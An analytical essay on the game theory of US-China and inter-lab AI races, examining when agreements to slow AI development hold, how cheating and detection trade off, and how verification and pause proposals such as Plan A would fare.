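Ash's 50% threshold is therefore right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is 9 times as bad, the game changes at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold.

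The post correctly treats an agreement as feasible in principle from that point on, but at the threshold itself each government would need to be certain that the other would hold back. With the post's payoffs, which make losing as bad as winning is good, a government should hold back only if its confidence that its rival will do the same is above (1 − q)W / qD. The table shows the confidence required.

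| Chance of catastrophe | If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good | If it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Prisoner's dilemma | Certainty |
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | 19% confidence |
| 10% | Certainty | 9% confidence |
| 15% | 63% confidence | 6% confidence |
| 30% | 26% confidence | 2% confidence |

Small disagreements about the risk greatly change how much verification a president needs. One who accepts the 9-to-1 ratio and puts the risk at 10% needs perfect verification, while one who puts it at 30% could rely on satellites and a few well-placed spies.

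Nobody can measure either the chance of catastrophe or the ratio. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". But these are company executives, and heads of government would have to agree to a treaty. The ratio is just as uncertain. One reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning far more than the author assumes.

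### How decisive winning would be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI could be behind permanently, so the temptation to break out of any arms control agreement would be too great. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive military advantage, but they think this is a reason not to race.

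A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the winner lost control of its system, it would face something stronger than its own armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to protect from China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that AI is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

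In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting their text.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so any probability above one in nine is enough. That fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. They expect little need for enforcement and regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology.

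In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States believes that it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still an assurance game, because the United States would prefer mutual restraint to the 10% risk. The required confidence is much higher than in their table because racing here gives a 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcome, whereas in the table it barely helps against a rival that is also racing. Showing that AI is an assurance game therefore settles less than they suggest.

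*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between countries in which the size of the prize can vary. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which everyone loses C. A country that pauses is slower but has no chance of causing one.

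For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier even if nobody becomes more afraid of the technology. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. Doubling the measure of uncertainty lowers the upper threshold in the winner-takes-all race from 8.9 to about 2.2.

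An American lead could make restraint more attractive in Washington and less attractive in Beijing. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries raced or both paused. Under the same formulas and the lower level of uncertainty, the leader pauses once C is above about 1, even if the other country races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because its only real chance of winning is to cut corners. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races.

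The result that a country might pause alone depends on an odd assumption, which is that a country that pauses can still win. In the equal race, it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time. "Pause" here means something closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. If it meant stopping altogether in a winner-takes-all race, the cost of catastrophe would fall equally on both options, as it does in the RAND model when the rival accelerates, and no value of C would justify stopping alone. (The paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

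### What leaders believe, and when

A government acts on its own estimates of these numbers. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit the same year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows that governments worry, but not that they worry enough to stop. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the team concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than cost from racing. Vance's comparison of the mood around AI to the panic over COVID-19 suggests the same.

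The two governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both make the same assessment, and list this among the limits of their model. If Washington thinks the danger is large and Beijing thinks it is small, the United States is in an assurance game and China is in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof of American restraint would then not restrain China, and the agreement would need penalties or technical prevention even though the United States wanted only reassurance. Talks such as the AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to hold in 2026 might narrow the disagreement. China may also not be racing in the way Americans fear. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that it may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on frontier models. If so, evidence of what Chinese laboratories are doing would be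 valuable to Washington even without a treaty.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, fear of catastrophe no longer restrains anyone. He takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the shared catastrophe appears on both sides of each country's calculation and cancels out, however large it is. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", countries may deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good. This region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He expects that even smaller AI disasters would not slow the race.

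RAND's own table contains this result, even though it seems to contradict the RAND result. When the rival accelerates, c appears in both payoffs there too. The disagreement is over whether two countries that are already racing can return to making choices with the expectation that the other will be careful. They could if both stopped at about the same time and each could see that the other had stopped. Tan assumes that this doesn't happen, which is a fair description of a race without verification, but his argument doesn't rule it out.

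His own remedies change the payoffs directly. One is private liability, but in his two-player model it would have to reach twice the cost of the catastrophe, far more than any developer could pay. The other is sharing the prize, for instance through a clause requiring the winner to hand over part of its windfall. In the RAND example, reducing the gap between first and second place from 80 to 20 cuts the gain from accelerating from 24 to 6, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile. But the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it.

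Cooperation also becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Rivals who meet repeatedly can often sustain a deal, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds and find that cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. When AGI is close, there may be no next round for punishment. Punishment also requires detecting the cheating, so they consider verification even more relevant when countries choose repeatedly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to leaving an existing agreement, where the first to defect improves its chance of winning but gives up the lower risk that the agreement provides.

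### Safety, speed and what rivals know

Countries and laboratories can also race in small steps, cutting a few months of testing at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this with teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, competitive pressure makes teams skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely.

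Knowing a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous, as an invented example shows. Laboratory A needs 22 months to build a system and laboratory B needs 24. Full safety work would take either of them another ten months, and each month of it they skip adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Both care only about finishing first. If A knows that B could finish in month 24 by skipping all safety work, A can do at most two months of its own without falling behind. It skips the other eight and accepts a 16% risk. With a known lead of ten months, it could have completed all the safety work. The danger is therefore greatest when the rivals are close together and know it. If neither knew where the other stood, A couldn't tell how much safety work it had to skip, and B couldn't tell whether skipping it would be enough to win.

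Ignorance of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one, which never came close to completion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how changes in what rivals know affect such races, and Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that these changes can promote cooperation.

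The effect of technical assurance on a race depends on which facts it reveals. A government that sees evidence of a rival keeping to a limit on training has a reason to keep to it as well, but if it also learns that the rival is only two months behind, it has a reason to skip its own safety tests. Checking software of the kind Harack describes, which reports only whether a rule was kept, would reassure governments without giving them this reason to rush. That is a reason to prefer narrow checks even where neither side has military secrets to protect.

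### The same choice among companies

Catalini and colleagues apply their model to competing laboratories as well as countries, and in 2026 several companies discussed the problem publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

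The old pledge committed the company to hold back even if its rivals didn't, and holding back alone is worth zero in both games. The new pledge resembles the front-runner's strategy in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the front-runner can pause because it would probably win anyway. The new pledge doesn't show which game Anthropic thinks it is in, since a company that wanted a general slowdown and one that would race regardless could both have written it.

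Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, is better evidence that at least one laboratory wants others to hold back with it. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

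The companies started with the step that would put them at the least disadvantage if nobody else followed. A laboratory can have evaluators in its offices and still train at full speed, but it falls behind if it slows down alone. Altman's support for the general idea required no sacrifice and shouldn't count for much. His promise on evaluators should count for more, because outsiders can check whether he keeps it and the evaluators might later supply the evidence each company would want before slowing down.

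If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint, a laboratory needs all of its competitors to hold back. Suppose it has four competitors and thinks that each, independently, is 90% likely to do so. The chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just under the two thirds that the assurance game requires. For similar reasons, Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries to their model would make a pause harder to sustain.

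## When secret cheating pays under an agreement

Once rivals have agreed to hold back, each can race in secret while the others comply. The violator then has a head start as well as a chance at the prize. Aarne and Petrie propose guarantee processors as a way to police AI agreements. In an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they work out when a rival would gain by cheating in this way.

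### A head start against a shared danger

Their model has two countries and four numbers:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country.
- Winning an unrestricted race is worth V.
- An unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both countries with probability q.
- If there is no catastrophe, the country that broke the agreement first wins with probability w.

Losing the race counts as zero, and so does catastrophe. When a country discovers that its rival has cheated, it abandons the agreement too. A violator therefore gets V only if the race ends safely and it wins, so cheating is worth V × (1 − q) × w on average. The agreement holds if this is less than 1, which means that

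w < 1 / (V × (1 − q))

Aarne and Petrie suggest that V is at most 1.5 and q at least 10%. If V is 1.5 and q is 10%, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74, so a country would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was at least about three in four. If V is 2, the threshold drops to 0.56. A 33% chance of catastrophe would bring it back up to about 0.75.

If the danger is great enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a country that is certain to win. The paper gives this level as "P(doom) > 1 / U(W)", or q above 1/V in the notation used here, but that is a mistake. Putting w = 1 into the paper's own inequality shows that q has to be above

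1 − 1/V

The two formulas agree only when V is 2. The danger has to exceed 33% when V is 1.5 and 75% when V is 4, but the printed formula gives 67% and 25%. The printed version implies that a bigger prize makes cheating easier to deter, which can't be right. The corrected version is the threshold W / (W + D) from the dispute over Hunter Ash's 50% figure, with the badness of a catastrophe, D, set to 1 and the gain from winning, W, set to V − 1. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's numerical examples.

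### What fast detection changes

Technical assurance works by lowering w, the violator's chance of winning. If a country discovers a violation almost immediately, it can restart its own program from nearly the same position as the violator, whose chance of winning then stays close to one half. A violation that goes undiscovered for a year gives the violator a year's lead.

Aarne and Petrie don't specify how fast w rises with delay. As a rough illustration, suppose a violator has an even chance of winning if caught in time and always wins otherwise. Then w = 1 − d/2, where d is the chance of timely detection.

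| V | q | Agreement holds if w is below | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 89% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 | 51% |

In two of the three cases, inspectors who catch just over half of all violations in time are good enough. Inspectors make no difference if V × (1 − q) is below 1, because neither country wants to cheat anyway. Even instant detection fails if it is above 2, because both countries would then prefer an open race to an agreement. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, that happens once V exceeds about 2.2.

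In Gan's model of a pause, deterring cheating takes even less detection, about 32%. Complying is worth 2.5, cheating undetected 3.2, and getting caught 1.0, so a violator risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. By contrast, in the first row of the table, the possible gain and loss are both about a third of a point. Gan warns that at 32% detection, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. By his formula, reducing that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. A government that doesn't trust its estimate of the rival's temptation may well want to pay for the extra monitoring.

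### If losing is better than extinction

Aarne and Petrie admit that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Roussel and colleagues count a "safe loss" as a separate outcome for this reason. If losing is worth L, then cheating is worth

(1 − q) × (V × w + L × (1 − w))

With V = 1.5, q = 10% and L = 0.3, the expression becomes 0.9 × (1.5w + 0.3 − 0.3w), or 1.08w + 0.27, which is below 1 only if w is below about 0.68. This threshold is lower than the 0.74 found when losing was worth nothing, because a violator that loses the race still keeps something. The required chance of timely detection therefore rises from 52% to 65%.

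The change matters more when V is 2 and q is 10%, because the threshold then falls from 0.56 to 0.48. A violator that is caught at once still has an even chance of winning, which is above the new threshold, so no inspection system could save the agreement. If q is 33%, the threshold falls only from 0.75 to 0.70. For governments that value winning highly and think the danger is modest, Aarne and Petrie are too optimistic in expecting their basic conclusions to hold under more realistic assumptions.

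The value of losing also affects whether the other country would retaliate. In Aarne and Petrie's model it always would, because a country that stays out of the race gets nothing. Gan treats retaliation as a choice. With his baseline numbers, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting its program and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But when he uses a scenario in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather wait, and then no amount of monitoring deters the follower. A greater danger therefore makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make the threat to retaliate less believable. (In that scenario, the threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research during the pause, which makes a race more survivable.)

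### Whose estimates count

The authors assumed the values of V and q, choosing V = 1.5 as a compromise. V would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. Even at V = 2, the agreement needs the 89% detection shown in the table.

For q, they start from the median estimate in a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, a 5% chance of extinction. They raise this to 10% because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that governments would cooperate, and probably weren't counting lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. They also argue that governments would not be negotiating if they thought the risk was tiny. That argument is reasonable on the day of signing, but the agreement also has to hold under later leaders, who may think differently.

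Individual experts often give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and up to 25% from Amodei. At 25%, with V at 1.5, a country would need almost a 90% chance of winning before it cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

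A government's estimate can change quickly in a crisis. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) writes that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke says strong beliefs of this kind persuaded states to accept international nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. A leader who applied Kennedy's estimate to an AI race and put V at 1.5 would have nothing to gain from cheating, even if he were certain to win.

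But neither government can see the other's estimates. Suppose Washington assumes that Beijing's V is 1.5 and its q is 10%, and pays for enough monitoring to keep w at 0.65. If V is really 2, Beijing will cheat. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) describes one rough answer as maximizing "excess deterrence", which here would mean pushing w well below the threshold Washington thinks is necessary.

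A government that changes its mind might also leave openly, if the agreement lets it. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty, and recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. In the model, an open exit is much less dangerous than a secret one because it gives neither country a head start.

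### Signing from unequal positions

A country that is ahead has less reason to sign. Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race might still join, given plausible values of V and q. But with their example values it wouldn't, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and the agreement only 1. It would sign only if it put q, the chance of catastrophe, above about 17%.

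The laggard expects only 0.27 from the race, so it has enough to gain from an agreement to offer the leader a concession. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions without specifying any. The laggard might, for instance, accept a lower compute cap than the leader's or worse terms of trade. If the laggard gives up 0.1 and the leader gains 0.1, the agreement is worth 1.1 to the leader and 0.9 to the laggard, and both should sign. The concession also changes who is tempted to cheat later. The leader's threshold for w rises to 0.81, but the laggard's falls to 0.67, so the inspectors would have to watch the laggard more closely.

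This matters for the United States, which Finke assumes is about seven months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and use sanctions if necessary, but an American president would sign mainly out of fear of the alternative.

An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage gives the follower more reason to cheat. In Gan's model, the agreement gives each country the share of control it would expect from a race. If the follower's share drops from 50% to 40%, the agreement is worth less to it, and by his formulas the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 32% to 43%.

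In that case, the leader may have to make the concessions, and money is a poor way to do it. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that a laggard paid in one go could take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard can expect the payments to stop once it is too far behind to be a threat. They propose instead that the leader share some of its technology while the laggard gives up the dangerous kind. This keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, though, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other states with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build weapons.

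A laggard can also use threats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development. The two governments agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, and China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains. The threat makes racing worth less to the leader, much as a higher q would. But the threat works only if the leader believes it, and a laggard that has to prove it is serious may end up starting the war.

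### Doubtful evidence

In the model, a country has either cheated or not, and any violation its rival detects ends the agreement. Real conduct is harder to classify. A government might refuse one inspection, or quietly study how to defeat a guarantee processor without using what it learns. Ending the agreement over something small would also harm the accuser. With V = 1.5 and q = 10%, an evenly matched race is worth only 0.675 to each country, so a threat to start one over a refused inspection is hard to believe. A patient violator could exploit this with a series of small violations, none serious enough to end the agreement.

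Evidence is also a matter of degree. Suppose satellites photograph a new power line running to an undeclared building, and such a photograph is ten times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't. An official who had put the chance of cheating at 2% should raise it to 17%, while one who had put it at 50% should raise it to 91%. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, stresses that both officials are reasoning correctly. They disagree because they started with different levels of trust in the rival.

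O'Neill also shows that better verification can leave a government less certain. Suppose that under the old system, the government thought there was a 30% chance that its rival was cheating. An alarm that was ten times as likely if the rival was cheating as if it wasn't would raise this to 81%. A new system produces evidence twice as strong, but the rival knows this and is less likely to cheat, so the government starts from 5% and an alarm raises its estimate only to 51%. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill argues that they should have judged the system by its results rather than by their own state of mind.

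A system that raises an alarm at everything will catch every violation, but it will also lead to false accusations. Suppose any accusation ends the agreement and starts an even race, and a violator who escapes accusation always wins. The table compares two policies, again with V = 1.5 and q = 10%.

| Policy | Violations caught in time | False accusations | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
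|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse on strong evidence | 60% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Accuse on weak evidence | 90% | 40% | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Both policies deter cheating, the second by a wider margin. But the agreement is worth less to both countries under the second policy, because it collapses by mistake two times in five. A policy of responding to an accusation with a closer inspection before anyone retaliates would be better than either. Gan leaves false findings out of his model and acknowledges that they could make cooperation harder.

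### After a violation comes to light

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover if the violation has not yet created too large an advantage. Both sides would have to want to restore it. With the same values of V and q, the violator would return if its chance of winning from its current position were below 0.74. The other country's expected payoff from an even race is 0.675. If it forgives the violation, it gets 1, unless the violator has another secret project that wins the race, in which case it gets 0. It should therefore forgive only if it thinks the chance that the violator has such a project is below about a third.

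That may be hard to believe just after finding a secret data centre, since one hidden site may mean there are others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to make up for the lost trust.

The United States and the Soviet Union recovered from a serious violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let them build certain large radars only along their borders, facing outward, so that neither could use them to run a national missile defence. The Soviets built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border. They said it was for tracking objects in space. They also let visitors tour it, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* called virtually unheard of for a secret Soviet military site.

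The tour did not satisfy the United States, which declared in 1988 that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989), and demolition began the following year. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar. If so, the leaders whom the treaty was supposed to deter did not fully know what their own country was doing. A model with one decision-maker per country leaves out this possibility.

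The thirty-storey radar was an unusually easy violation to undo. The Soviets gave it up before finishing it, so they had gained little from it. The United States could also withhold a new arms treaty that the Soviets wanted. But a government caught after a secret training run might already have a working model. The government could let inspectors watch it dismantle the data centre, but they could not be sure that it had deleted every copy of the model.

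## How much time there is to answer a secret violation

If a government finds a rival's secret training run only after the model exists, there is little left to stop. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore look for methods that give warning before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Nuclear inspectors have the same aim and can quantify it.

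A country that decides to build a bomb first needs enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Breakout time is how long it would take to produce that much:

breakout time = material still needed ÷ material produced per month

If a country needs 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, has none, and could make 5 kilograms a month, its breakout time is five months. American officials defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by saying that fewer centrifuges and a smaller uranium stockpile would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

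The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, decides how often to visit using a related estimate of how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into parts for a bomb. Fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium would take days or weeks, so the agency aims to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing. The goal is three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs chemical processing first, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. The agency can relax these intervals once it has concluded that a country is hiding nothing.

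Such a timetable works only at sites the inspectors know about. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

### Why AI has no breakout time

An AI version of the formula would divide the computation needed for a decisive system by the computation a violator's chips can do each month. Intelligence agencies could estimate what the chips can do, but nobody knows how much computation a decisive system needs. The laboratory in the earlier example finishes its secret run in 87 days. If a decisive system took ten times as much computation, the same laboratory would need almost two and a half years. An inspector who doesn't know which figure is right can't tell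 whether to inspect every month or every year.

Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation an AI needs for a given ability. It is also unclear what would count as a decisive advantage in AI. A country's neighbours must take even one bomb seriously, but having slightly better AI than a rival may give a country a large advantage or none.

A pause also affects the two technologies differently. If a country stops enriching uranium and builds no more centrifuges, its breakout time is the same a year later. If it stops training frontier models, its companies will probably keep installing chips to serve customers, and a secret training run could use those chips.

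### A clock that starts with the pause

Gan uses the level at which the leading country stopped as the endpoint, which avoids the question of how much computation is decisive. The response window is then the time a secret programme needs to reach that level, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own.

In his main example, the two countries pause when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes research at full speed, it advances in two ways:

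follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. But the follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause, and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A follower that waits a year before cheating can therefore do its own research twice as fast as on the first day, and one that waits two years can do it four times as fast. The gap in capability stays the same, but the follower closes it in 8.6 months if it waits one year and in 5.74 months if it waits two.

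The shrinking window makes inspection more expensive. Gan treats discovery as a matter of chance, with an average of m findings a month. The probability of catching a violator within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

The 32% chance of timely discovery that deters cheating in his model requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and avoiding a race is worth 1.5 to each, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Combining the two conditions gives the shortest window at which the agreement is worth having:

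0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Average months to discovery that inspectors must achieve | Cost to each country (worth paying up to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 |

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but only on terms that neither country would accept.

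The inspections in the top row work because these governments are fairly easy to deter, even though inspectors who take 31 months on average will usually miss a programme that needs only 12. Cutting a violator's chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at Gan's prices, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. In his example, then, the agreement is worth enough to justify the cost of deterrence, but not the cost of much security if deterrence fails.

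A fixed timetable like the nuclear one would also go out of date. A promise to find any secret programme within ten months would be enough if the follower started cheating on the first day of the pause. But if it started in month 12, it would catch up in 8.6 months, so ten months would be too long.

Small changes move the last date at which the agreement holds:

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
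|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer, and so more valuable, without making a secret race safer. The figure of 31.8 months isn't quite comparable with the others because the pause in the example lasts 36 months. A follower that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the calculation no longer applies.

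There is much less time to respond if the follower has more compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the original price. At half the price, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

### How far to trust the dates

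Gan chose the payoffs himself, and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The example also assumes fairly mild risks, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries comply, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. When he puts that scenario's risks into the game, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1, when the leader's threat to retaliate becomes believable, to month 10.4.

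If the world is safer and the 75% falls to 25%, the agreement also fails almost immediately, because avoiding a race is worth less and the countries will pay less for inspectors. The 18.9-month figure therefore depends on the danger being high enough to make monitoring worthwhile but low enough to make retaliation believable.

The six-month lag is close to the seven months that Finke assumes for China. Epoch AI tracks another common measure, how far open models (those anyone can download) trail the best closed ones. But a lag of this kind shows only how long after one model's release another reaches similar scores. It leaves out unreleased models and doesn't show how long a follower would take to catch a leader that had stopped. In Gan's example, catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

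Epoch AI's count of chips offers another rough check. In its own research, Gan's follower performs as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. If most of the chips that Epoch AI traced to large companies are in American hands, China has about 7% as many. Under Gan's assumptions, that would let it do its own research at about 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13%, and an agreement with a follower like that holds only until month 8. (The count includes chips that serve customers, so it is an imperfect guide to research.)

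The rate of compute growth is harder to check. Sales figures show how fast companies bought chips while they were racing. During a pause, they might buy fewer because they could not train bigger models, or more because existing models had become so useful.

Being overtaken during the pause may not matter. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits out all 36 months. But once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. How soon the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

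### Plan A

Gan presents his model as a test that one proposal in particular, Plan A, has to pass. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, recommends Plan A and sets it out year by year in *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it does think they can delay it until the world is ready. In *AI 2040*, governments delay it from 2030 to 2040.

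In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both countries can audit. Companies keep developing AI there, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In 2035 development pauses with AI at the level of the best human experts. Those AI systems then work on making more powerful ones safe, and development restarts in 2040 if they have succeeded.

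The pause is planned to last 60 months, far beyond any of Gan's dates. Plan A also gives up the leader's head start. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier, and wants developers to publish how they train their models. By 2035 the two countries would be nearly equal. For such countries, Gan asks how big a secret lead would have to be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If it is the progress made in the first 18 months, cooperation is supportable until month 22.8.

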